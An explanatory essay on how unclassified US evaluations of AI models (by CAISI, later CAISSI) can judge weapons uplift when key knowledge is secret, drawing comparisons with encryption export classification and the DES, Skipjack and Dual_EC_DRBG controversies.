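# Unclassified evaluations of dual-use AI capabilities and what they can certify about weapons uplift

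## What is an unclassified capability evaluation, and what is weapons uplift?

An unclassified capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, using questions, tasks and scoring that contain no classified information. Governments and AI companies run these evaluations partly to judge whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. That help is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of success that comes from having the model. A high test score can be a very poor measure of uplift, and the gap between the two is harder to check when some of the relevant knowledge is secret.

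In June 2025 US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute, a testing office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI was to "lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security" and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". But governments keep secret some of the knowledge that makes a weapons threat serious, so CAISI's testers have to judge a danger that depends partly on facts they aren't allowed to put in a question.

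### The agencies involved

CAISI has since changed its name. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI", though existing legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, so it was almost certainly renamed in those two weeks. Its job stayed the same, and the 2025 sentence about unclassified evaluations still appears on its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI" and the same named risks after it.

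The American office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, gets, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It works with AI developers under voluntary agreements. The executive branch created the office, and a bill to put it into law passed a House committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The UK institute is a government body that tests advanced models and has run joint exercises with the American office.

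Two much older US agencies hold secrets relevant to these tests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons and has run classified tests of AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of Defense, intercepts foreign communications and makes and breaks codes.

A taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) links CAISI to other federal agencies. The AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024 and served as its chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. They share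 expertise and equipment, develop evaluation methods, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find how it fails.

The taskforce's list of subjects begins with "radiological and nuclear security", but CAISI's own list of named risks doesn't include nuclear weapons in either the 2025 version or the current one. The omission doesn't bar CAISI from working on them, since the words "such as" leave the list open and its mandate also includes coordinating with the Energy Department on evaluations. Commerce gave no reason for the omission. The most plausible one is that an office with an unclassified remit can do little with nuclear weapons, because US law restricts knowledge about them more strictly than any other kind.

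### What "classified" covers

Information usually becomes classified when an authorized US official decides that its release would harm national security. The official chooses one of three levels based on the expected harm: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. A person needs both a clearance at that level and a work reason to see the material.

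Nuclear information is classified differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to generate energy. This information is classified from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it, and stays classified until the government decides otherwise. On the government's reading, a test-writer's sufficiently good question about weapons design, or a model's sufficiently good answer to it, could therefore be classified even if nobody involved had ever seen a secret document.

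Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not classified but that officials may share only under stated limits. It includes some export-controlled technical data and many law-enforcement files. Unclassified information is therefore not always public, and an agency can withhold every question in an evaluation that contains no classified information.

### Uplift as a difference

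Most of the abilities in question are dual-use, which means that they serve both legitimate work and the making or use of weapons. A model that can plan a laboratory procedure or find a flaw in software is useful to a great many honest people. Showing that the ability exists tells an evaluator very little about harm, and so the more useful quantity is a comparison:

**Uplift = P(success with the model and other tools) − P(success with the other tools alone)**

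Here P is a probability, and both probabilities refer to the same actor, task and period of time. All three must be specified for the number to have a definite meaning. They come from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, in what stages, and with what skills and resources.

Piano tuning is a harmless illustration, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly on a written exam for piano tuners. A hundred people who have never tuned a piano each get a weekend, an old upright, a tuning lever, a phone app that shows pitch, and whatever videos they can find. Ten finish with a piano that a professional would accept. Another hundred beginners get all of this plus the model, and thirteen succeed. The uplift is 0.13 − 0.10, or three percentage points, even though the model scored 95% on the exam. Most of the beginners failed because they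 couldn't turn a stiff pin so that the string held its pitch, a skill the exam didn't test.

The same model can have a different uplift for different people. A working tuner succeeds 99 times in 100 with or without the model, so the uplift is zero. It is also zero for a beginner with no tuning lever, who fails either way. Uplift can be negative if the model confidently gives bad advice and people snap strings. A model with a poor exam score can still provide uplift. If it knows little theory but can listen to a recording and name the string that has slipped, it might take the beginners from ten successes to thirty-five.

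Researchers who study tests would call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. NIST raises the same concern about AI benchmarks generally, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Its example is inferring a system's "mathematical reasoning" from its accuracy on maths problems. A claim about weapons uplift goes further beyond the test result, because it concerns what a person manages to do, and the test usually involves no person.

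NIST covers benchmarks and uplift in separate guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on benchmarks, with comments open until March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on uplift for comment on 24 November, with a deadline in February 2027. CAISI, the US government's testing office, was therefore still consulting on how to measure uplift nearly a year and a half after it received its mandate.

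If a rival company's model is already freely available, it counts among "the other tools" in the formula, which reduces the uplift attributed to a new model. Small uplifts can still add up. If ten models come out in succession and each adds two percentage points to the actor's chance of success, ten evaluators can each truthfully report a small uplift while the chance rises by twenty points. An evaluator needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in some earlier year, to measure how dangerous the world has become, and the current baseline to measure the difference a particular release makes. If an uplift figure is reported without its baseline, readers can't tell which of the two it measures.

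Uplift is also very hard to measure when success is rare. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 attempts to 3 in 1,000 is an uplift of 0.2 percentage points, but it triples the success rate. Whether that matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success does, and for a weapon that could kill thousands, that harm may outweigh everything else. Detecting the difference by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect) would take a trial with nearly 8,000 people in each group. Nobody is going to recruit that many, so evaluators use easier tasks, where more people succeed, and then have to argue from those results to the real task.

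Several inputs to this comparison may be secret, although the arithmetic is not. The evaluator has to choose a task, but the people who know which step really defeats would-be weapon makers may be unable to say so in public. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as success, and the difference between an answer that works and one that merely sounds expert may itself be classified. The second probability, the one without the model, depends on what a given group can already do, which is the sort of thing intelligence agencies know but don't publish. An evaluator without access to this information has to estimate it or find a substitute.

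A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the effort testers make to draw out its best performance through prompts, tools and removed safeguards. A model may refuse a question but answer it well once its developer turns off the refusals, or it may fail at a long calculation until testers give it software for the task. Low scores after light elicitation are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a determined user might work much harder than the testers did.

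To certify a claim is to vouch for it, with stated scope and confidence, so that others can rely on it. With enough evidence, an evaluator could certify that a model raises a lone graduate chemist's chance of success at a particular task, within a year, by less than one percentage point. That claim is far more useful to a government deciding what to do about the model than a report that it answered 82 of 100 questions, but an exam score alone is far from enough to support it.

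### Material, place and result

An evaluation's test material (questions, tasks and scoring), the place where it runs, and its result can each be open or secret. It is better to describe them separately, though people tend to apply one label to the whole evaluation. The place matters because a tester who types a classified question into a commercial chatbot discloses it to the company that runs the chatbot. To test a model with classified material, either the model has to move into a secured facility or the facility needs an approved connection to it.

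Each of the three can be open or secret independently of the others, which makes eight combinations. In the table, "secret" means anything kept from the public, whether it is classified or simply unpublished. The examples are illustrative.

| Material | Place | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | Open | A developer runs a public chemistry quiz on its own servers and publishes the score |
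| Open | Open | Secret | An agency runs the same quiz on a commercial cloud and keeps the score to itself |
| Open | Secret | Open | An agency runs the quiz in a secured facility, to protect an unreleased model, and publishes the score |
| Open | Secret | Secret | Weapons scientists put textbook questions to a model in a secured facility and classify their verdict on the answers |
| Secret | Open | Open | A laboratory keeps its questions private, so that no developer can train on them, but runs them online and publishes the total |
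| Secret | Open | Secret | A contractor runs private biosecurity questions online and reports only to the developer |
| Secret | Secret | Open | An agency uses classified questions in a secured facility and publishes a one-line finding |
| Secret | Secret | Secret | An agency does the same and publishes nothing |

The two rows that combine secret material with an open place work only for questions that are private but not classified. Evaluators often keep questions private for a reason unrelated to national security law: once a question is on the internet, its answer may end up in a model's training data.

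The test in the fourth row counts as a classified evaluation even though every question in it comes from a textbook, because classification of any part is enough, whether the questions, the scoring, the threshold for concern or the result. Even when public questions reveal nothing sensitive, an expert's remark that the model got number 17 right might reveal a good deal. The US government has also been moving towards tests with more closed parts. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a page in a database of AI laws, summarizes an executive order of June 2026 that provides for classified benchmarking of AI models.

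An agency can also withhold a result without classifying it, and that may be the more common problem. ABC News reported that in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. Publication had not stopped entirely, since NIST lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. CAISI's mandate is unclassified testing, so classification isn't the obvious explanation for the missing reports. An unpublished result gives outsiders about as little to rely on as a classified one.

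## How do export controls classify encryption without revealing secrets?

For decades, the US government has regulated encryption exports through published rules while keeping secret much of what it knows about breaking encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and private messages, but also hides foreign governments' messages from the NSA. A company that sells encryption products abroad has to follow the export rules, and it can do so without learning which ciphers the NSA can break.

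In export control, classifying a product means finding the entry that describes it on a control list, much as an importer finds the right customs code. It does not mean marking the product Secret. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which give the list legal force.

According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, the Commerce Control List has ten categories, and encryption is in Category 5, Part 2, "Information Security". The main entry for encryption hardware is 5A002, and 5D002 covers the equivalent software. Both come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which several dozen countries agree on a common list of dual-use goods.

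### Purpose, key length and function

An exporter first checks whether the regulations cover the product. They usually don't cover source code that anyone can download, though in some cases the publisher must first notify the government by email. This exclusion doesn't extend to a commercial product built on open-source code, because the bureau treats the product as a new item.

The next test is what the cryptography is for. Entry 5A002 covers only cryptography that keeps data confidential. It excludes a keycard system that uses cryptography only to check who is at the door, regardless of key length. It also excludes digital signatures, copy protection, and encryption that supports entertainment or medical records.

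The bureau's *Key Length* gives a threshold of 56 bits for symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Longer keys count towards control. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker with no better method can try them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which a hundred computers that each test a million keys a second could try in about three hours. At the same rate, trying every 56-bit key would take about 23 years, and trying every 256-bit key would take more than 10⁶¹ years.

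Public-key encryption uses two different but mathematically related keys. Solving the underlying mathematical problem is faster than guessing the key, so keys have to be longer to give the same protection. The thresholds are 512 bits for systems that rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, 512 for one common form of the discrete logarithm problem, and 112 for elliptic curves. The elliptic-curve figure is easy to derive, because the best published general attack takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps for an n-bit key, or about 2⁵⁶ steps for a 112-bit key. The factoring figure matches a 56-bit key much more loosely and depends on how good factoring methods are. If the NSA had a faster method than the published ones, the equivalent of a 56-bit key would be longer than 512 bits, and readers of the regulation could not tell.

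To fall inside the entry, a product with long keys must also have information security, communications, networking, computing or data storage as its primary function. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda. The machine's main purpose is to sell drinks, so it stays outside the entry. A general Wi-Fi chip for phones falls inside, but a chip that connects a utility meter only to particular meter readers could fall outside.

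Exclusion notes then remove some products that would otherwise qualify, including certain smart cards, equipment limited to banking, cordless phones with a range under 400 metres and no end-to-end encryption, and some short-range wireless devices that use published standards.

The last test is the mass-market note. Under the bureau's *Mass market (Section 740.17)*, a product that the public can readily buy may move from 5A002 or 5D002 to 5A992.c or 5D992.c, which are more lightly controlled entries that require no licence for most destinations. Officials consider the price, the quantity sold, the usual customers, the sales channels and the skill needed to use the product. Two products with the same cipher can therefore be classified differently if their makers sell them differently.

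A maker can answer all of these questions from its own design documents and sales plans, without knowing how hard it would be for the NSA to break the product.

### Self-classification and the 30-day request

Products that stay under the main entries still rarely need an individual licence. License Exception ENC, set out in the bureau's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, allows most exports to most places if the exporter follows the required procedure. It excludes the countries under the tightest US restrictions but sets no limit on key length.

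| Route | Typical products | What the exporter submits | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No submission | Items a US company sends to its own foreign subsidiaries | Nothing | None |
| Self-classification | Most ordinary encryption products | A yearly report, for some products | None |
| Classification request | Large network equipment, unpublished ciphers, forensic tools, code-breaking products | A technical questionnaire and product documents | 30 days for many destinations |

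Listed features again determine whether a product takes the second or third route. Network equipment, for example, needs a request if it uses keys longer than 80 bits and can carry at least 250 megabits of encrypted traffic per second over a wide-area network. A product that its maker has customized for a government also needs one.

After filing a request, the exporter can usually ship at once to a list of mostly allied countries. For other destinations, it waits 30 days and may then ship if the bureau hasn't objected, although the bureau can pause the waiting period while it gathers more information. According to the bureau's *Encryption review (CCATS)*, the exporter submits the questionnaire plus a data sheet, specifications or a marketing brochure. The bureau sends back a formal classification, called a CCATS.

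In the bureau's questionnaire, *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*, makers must describe every encryption algorithm and key length, how the product generates and manages keys, which communication protocols it supports, which components came from other companies, and how the product prevents users from altering the encryption. If the cipher is unpublished, they must describe it and hand over the algorithm's source code. They must also compare the product with each feature that triggers a request, giving figures where these apply.

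The regulation doesn't name the NSA, so the agency's part in this is easy to miss. The rules require every classification request to go to an "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, the army base where the NSA has its headquarters. Self-classification reports go there too, under the bureau's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 742*.

This arrangement protects secrets because the maker tells the government how the product works, but the government returns only an entry number and the paragraph of the rule that applies. NSA reviewers may know that a particular design would seriously hinder American eavesdropping, but the published procedure doesn't require them to tell the exporter.

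### A messaging app and a code-breaking product

Suppose a US company charges $3 for a phone app that encrypts texts and photos with AES-256, a published standard cipher with a 256-bit key. The app isn't free to the public, so the regulations apply. It uses encryption to keep messages confidential, its key is far longer than 56 bits, and its main function is communication. The bureau uses a chat app as an example of a product that belongs in Category 5, Part 2. None of the exclusion notes applies to the company's app.

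But anyone can buy the app cheaply from an app store and use it without training, so it meets the mass-market test and moves to 5D992.c. It isn't network equipment or a toolkit, and its cipher is a published standard, so the company can classify it without filing a request. The bureau's guidance describes a yearly report for self-classified mass-market products, but the regulation now requires one only for "certain" products, and an ordinary consumer app may not need it. If the company makes the app free to download after classifying it, the regulations no longer apply to it.

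The second product is a program that recovers the keys to other people's encrypted files. A separate entry, 5A004, covers hardware designed or modified for "cryptanalytic functions", which means defeating encryption, and 5D002 covers the equivalent software. The length of the program's own keys doesn't affect this classification, and the mass-market note doesn't exempt the program, even if the company sells it to the general public.

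The company has to file a request with the questionnaire before it may sell to private customers, immediately in the listed allied countries and after 30 days in most others. The bureau's *License Exception ENC* shows no authorization for government customers, so a sale even to a friendly government's police force would need an individual licence or a different exception. The company also has to report its sales twice a year.

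These controls are much stricter than those on the app, and they apply because the program was designed to break codes, even if it does so poorly. Software that can recover keys only from weak, decades-old ciphers falls under the same entry as software that defeats modern ones. The questionnaire does cover "cryptanalytic capability", so reviewers learn something about performance, but the program doesn't have to reach any score for the entry to apply.

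### How the limits loosened

Until 1996 the State Department controlled most encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. From 1992 the government let companies export mass-market software fairly easily if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list with Executive Order 13026 of 15 November 1996, the order that the bureau's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) names as the basis for the change. An interim rule followed on 30 December. For two years it allowed exports of 56-bit products by companies that promised to develop key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a spare copy of a user's key. Companies weren't happy. Comments collected in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Export licensing* include complaints about slower licensing at Commerce and about the criteria for holding spare keys. (The bureau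 has since changed its name to the Bureau of Industry and Security.)

The government largely stopped limiting key length in January 2000, when it began to let companies export technically reviewed products with keys of any length to non-government customers in most countries. In 2002 it opened the mass-market route to products with symmetric keys longer than 64 bits (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2002). The bureau's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) ended the 30-day wait and the twice-yearly sales reports for products of lesser security concern.

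The 56-bit threshold remains, but almost every modern product exceeds it, so classification now depends mostly on a product's function, its customers and how its maker sells it. An outsider in the 1990s could reasonably have taken the 40-bit limit as a hint about what the NSA could break quickly. The current threshold offers no such hint because it is so far below the key lengths people use.

### What a classification certifies

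A classification certifies that a product has certain listed features and therefore falls under a certain rule. If the maker classifies its own product, only the maker vouches for this. When a product goes through a classification request, the bureau vouches for the classification based on the maker's documents. The bureau can demand more technical information, but the standard procedure doesn't include a laboratory test. If the bureau doesn't reply within the 30 days, the exporter may ship the product even though the bureau has made no finding.

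According to the bureau's *Encryption FAQs* (2017), a reseller can rely on the manufacturer's classification without filing again, but a developer who builds somebody else's encryption into a new product has to classify that product separately.

The rules deal with users separately from the product's classification, through lists of countries and definitions of government customers. For example, the bureau counts a university as a "less sensitive" government user and a government research institute as a "more sensitive" one. These categories restrict who may receive a shipment, but regulators can't use them to predict what a lawful buyer will do with the product or who will have it five years later.

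The classification also doesn't establish whether an intelligence agency can break the encryption. Suppose a product uses 256-bit keys but picks them with a faulty random-number generator that can produce only a billion different keys. An attacker who knows about the fault can try them all almost immediately. The product's nominal key length is still 256 bits, so it belongs under the same entry as a sound product. An NSA reviewer might notice the fault from the maker's answers about key generation, but would have a reason not to mention it, since the agency could exploit it.

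This is a modest claim, and I think that is why the procedure works. The government can publish the whole test because the test doesn't measure what the government keeps secret.

### The 1996 National Research Council report

It's harder to say whether people without access to secrets can judge if the rules are sensible. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology, considered this question in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Thirteen of its 16 members held security clearances. The committee concluded that people could reasonably debate national cryptography policy without classified information. In its view, classified details mattered to particular operations but weren't essential to the general argument. It also recommended that companies be able to export 56-bit encryption products easily.

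There were good reasons to believe this about encryption. Anyone could calculate how long it would take to search through all the keys. Businesses could describe what they lost to theft and to foreign competitors, and the police could explain why they wanted wiretaps. The NSA's successes were secret, but a critic of the export limits could assume those successes were very valuable and still argue that the limits wouldn't preserve them for long.

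Six months later, Clinton issued an order that limited public debate further. He determined that discussing the foreign availability of comparable products in public or in court would expose classified information. Excluding this subject was awkward because foreign availability was one of the main arguments against the controls. If a customer could buy the same thing from a Swiss company, an American ban would mostly hurt American companies.

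Both positions have some merit. The public could discuss which foreign products were for sale, and anyone could buy one and read its advertised key length. But the NSA might have had secret evidence that the product was badly made and easy to break, in which case only its advertised specifications were comparable.

The committee's conclusion also rested partly on trust. Readers without clearances couldn't check that the secret material made no difference, so they had to rely on the members who had seen it, and those members could judge only what the agencies had shown them. The committee's word is still much better than an agency's assurance about its own secrets, because the committee was independent and willing to recommend looser controls than the government wanted.

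The committee's reasoning applies well to general AI policy, because people can debate without secret information whether companies should test models before release, who should run the tests, and how much risk is acceptable. But it is a poor guide to judging a particular model's uplift, because the secrets needed for that judgment are much closer to the operational detail the committee set aside than to the broad policy it thought the public could debate.

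### Export rules for model weights

The US government briefly tried to extend export classification to AI models themselves. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created entry 4E091 for the weights of some advanced models, as part of the regulation commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who copies them can run the model on their own computers.

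The entry relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Models with published weights were exempt, as were unpublished models weaker than the published ones.

For a typical language model, engineers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

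**Training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens**

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁶. A company can calculate this from its own records without asking the model any questions.

In that respect compute is like key length, but it's a much weaker guide to what the regulator wants to know. Key length determines how many keys an attacker would have to try, whereas compute only roughly tracks capability, and the relationship shifts as developers find better data and training methods. A threshold that picks out only the most capable models one year may miss equally capable ones two years later. The exemption for weaker unpublished models added a further complication, because if "weaker" means weaker in performance,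 an exporter has to test the models as well as add up their compute.

The government never enforced the entry. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that Commerce had only begun to rescind it. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinded the rule, although many accounts date the rescission to the May 2025 announcement.

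That regulation removed entry 4E091, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The regulation's new controls cover advanced chips and the data centres that rent out computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. The summary lists no new entry for weights, so the US appears to have no direct successor to 4E091 as of early December 2026. The removal is weak evidence about whether compute was a good measure. Commerce called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", mainly because of their effects on American industry, and the rule ended before anyone could see how well the threshold sorted models.

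Key length also gives regulators a guarantee that testing an AI model can't. Finding a 40-bit key takes at most 2⁴⁰ guesses, so the key's length limits how much protection it can give. A flaw in the product can only reduce that protection. A government worried about encryption too strong to break can therefore allow short keys without testing anything.

A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since stronger elicitation might raise the score. A government worried that models are too capable needs an upper bound, which it can't get from a model's design.

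Updates cause more trouble for the same reason. An encryption maker whose product needed a classification request has to file again if the cryptographic functions change, but not for a routine patch or a new name. The maker can tell from the design which kind of change it has made. But an AI model can gain new capabilities when its developer connects it to new software, even if the weights stay the same, and the developer won't know how much has changed without testing the model again.

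## What did public tests miss when the best knowledge was secret?

Public tests of security technology have left outsiders suspecting sabotage where there was none and relying on products that probably contained it. Four old disputes are useful for judging unclassified AI evaluations because enough has since become public to compare what outsiders could test with what insiders knew. Three concern encryption, and the fourth concerns computers that American companies wanted to sell abroad.

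### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that the US government adopted in 1977. The NSA advised IBM on the design.

The government published the whole DES cipher, so anyone could run it and try to break it, but it did not publish the reasons for the contents of eight lookup tables called S-boxes. Each table turns six bits into four. The rest of DES is linear, so without good tables an attacker could recover the key by solving fairly simple equations. In 1976 Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford worked out several of the rules behind the tables, which showed that they had not been filled in at random. Many people suspected a "trap door", a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use, but no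 test available at the time could show whether the tables were designed for that or for some other purpose.

Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a general method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then follows the difference through the cipher's 16 rounds of scrambling. DES mixes the key *k* into both messages with an operation called exclusive-or (⊕), and the key drops out when the attacker compares them:

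**(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b**

The S-boxes make some differences more likely than others. If a likely pattern of differences holds through enough rounds, the attacker can use it to deduce parts of the key.

DES resisted this attack much better than it would have with random tables. Coppersmith (1994), one of its designers, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team had known the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to defeat it. One rule was that a given input difference to an S-box could produce the same output difference for at most 8 of the 32 possible input pairs. Each S-box that the attacker's pattern passes through therefore cuts the pattern's chance of surviving by at least three quarters.

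The best pattern that Biham and Shamir found holds for two rounds about once in 234 tries. The attack needs it to hold six times in a row, covering twelve rounds, which happens about once in 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, tries. The attack needs roughly that many chosen messages, and the victim's machine would have to encrypt all of them, which is why Coppersmith called the attack infeasible.

IBM kept its design rules secret after talks with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. The public's suspicion of the tables was therefore mistaken. Coppersmith acknowledged that he was not a neutral witness, but anyone can check his main claim by running the published attack against the published tables.

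The insiders didn't know everything either. In the early 1990s the cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui devised a different attack, linear cryptanalysis. Coppersmith recalled that IBM's design rules did not include the one that would have best protected DES against it.

Outsiders also complained, correctly, that a 56-bit key was too short. They could work this out from the number of possible keys and the speed and price of chips, none of which was secret. In 1977 Hellman and Whitfield Diffie estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

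IBM had first proposed a 64-bit key for DES, and the NSA had pressed for a shorter one. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, assessed the decision for *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology. He knew of no technical justification for the shorter key and pointed out that it didn't make DES any faster. With a 64-bit key, the 1998 search would have taken 256 times as long, or about 20 months.

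So the NSA supported strong tables and a short key. It plausibly wanted a cipher that attackers could break only by trying every key, and a key short enough that a rich agency could do this before anyone else.

### Skipjack and its five reviewers

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the police recover the key with legal authority. Its cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key and 32 rounds. The NSA designed it and classified it Secret, so outsiders could study a chip's inputs and outputs but not the cipher itself.

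To reassure them, the government offered to show the algorithm to respected outside experts who would publish their findings. NIST invited eleven people, on condition that they obtain security clearances, and six declined. The other five included Walter Tuchman, who had worked on DES at IBM, and David Maher of AT&T, who was already working on a telephone that used the chip.

*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes how five reviewers evaluated the SKIPJACK cipher. They met for three days in June and three in July, and worked individually in between. The cipher's designer explained every feature to them. They ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer with help from NSA programmers, looked for weak keys, examined the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis, and compared the cipher with others that protected classified data.

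The reviewers acknowledged that matching the scale of the NSA's own review would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and evaluated Skipjack. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year.

The reviewers based their forecast about trying every key on simple arithmetic. A Skipjack key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so there are 2²⁴ times as many to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for a search of Skipjack keys to become as cheap as a search of DES keys was in 1993.

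The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues posted their first notes the next day, in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). By 2 July they had broken a version that kept all 32 rounds but omitted three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations. A personal computer could run the attack in seconds.

Their best-known result concerned Skipjack with one round removed. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005), the full version of a 1999 paper, identified a difference that can never appear at a certain point in the cipher. An attacker can discard any key that would produce it. The method takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, a quarter of the 2⁸⁰ needed to try every key, but it requires more than two million terabytes of memory. It fails against the full cipher because, with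 the last round restored, checking each pair of messages takes more work than it saves by eliminating keys.

The reviewers' claims held up as follows.

| Claim in 1993 | What happened |
|---|---|
| There is no significant risk that anyone will break Skipjack by trying every key in the next 30 to 40 years | Nobody is publicly known to have done it, though the forecast period runs until 2033 |
| There is no significant risk of a shortcut attack | The 31-round attack does not extend to the full 32 rounds |
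| Skipjack's strength does not depend on secrecy | The full cipher withstood these attacks after publication |
| Its internal structure must stay classified | The government published it five years later |

The panel's security claims held up well, especially for six weeks' work. But readers couldn't tell from "no significant risk" how large the safety margin was, and public analysts found within days that very small changes to the cipher made it insecure. This doesn't make the actual cipher weak, but it helps buyers judge how much to worry about future improvements in the attacks. The panel's report had given them no way to judge that.

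The panel had also put off judging the rest of the system. In 1994 Matt Blaze, another AT&T researcher, experimented with a device that used Skipjack and found a way to defeat the police access feature without needing to know anything about the secret cipher. The device used a 16-bit checksum to check the data that the police needed, so a user could get a forgery accepted after trying at most about 65,000 values.

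### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers make encryption keys with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret value into a long stream of bits that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can reconstruct the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four such generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had contributed.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the NSA also supplied. A point on such a curve can be multiplied by a number easily, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It publishes most of the bits of a coordinate of sQ as its output and uses sP to make its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = dQ. Then:

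**d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP**

That person can use a single output to work out the generator's next secret number and predict every later output. The usual version of the generator withholds only 16 bits of each output, which leaves about 65,000 possibilities to check.

Members of an industry standards group, including NIST, knew by 2005 that a trapdoor was possible. The next year, researchers showed that the output was also slightly biased. Withholding more bits would have removed the bias and made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA said no correction was necessary, and NIST accepted that.

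In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly showed how the trapdoor would work, and the security writer Bruce Schneier publicized their warning in *Wired*. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. The reply was probably honest but irrelevant, because outsiders could never have produced the missing evidence when points chosen with a known *d* look exactly like points chosen without one.

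NIST's testing programme made things worse. The standard let companies generate replacement points but recommended the NSA's, and a product had to include the NSA's points to pass validation. Customers who looked for the government's certificate could therefore have been reassured by a test that required the suspicious points. More than 50 validated products contained the generator, and some versions of a widely sold software library used it by default.

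In September 2013 the press published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Days later NIST recommended against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and later removed the generator from the standard. The case against the NSA is strong but remains circumstantial, because nobody has published the number *d*. Felten judged it "highly likely" that the agency had created a trapdoor.

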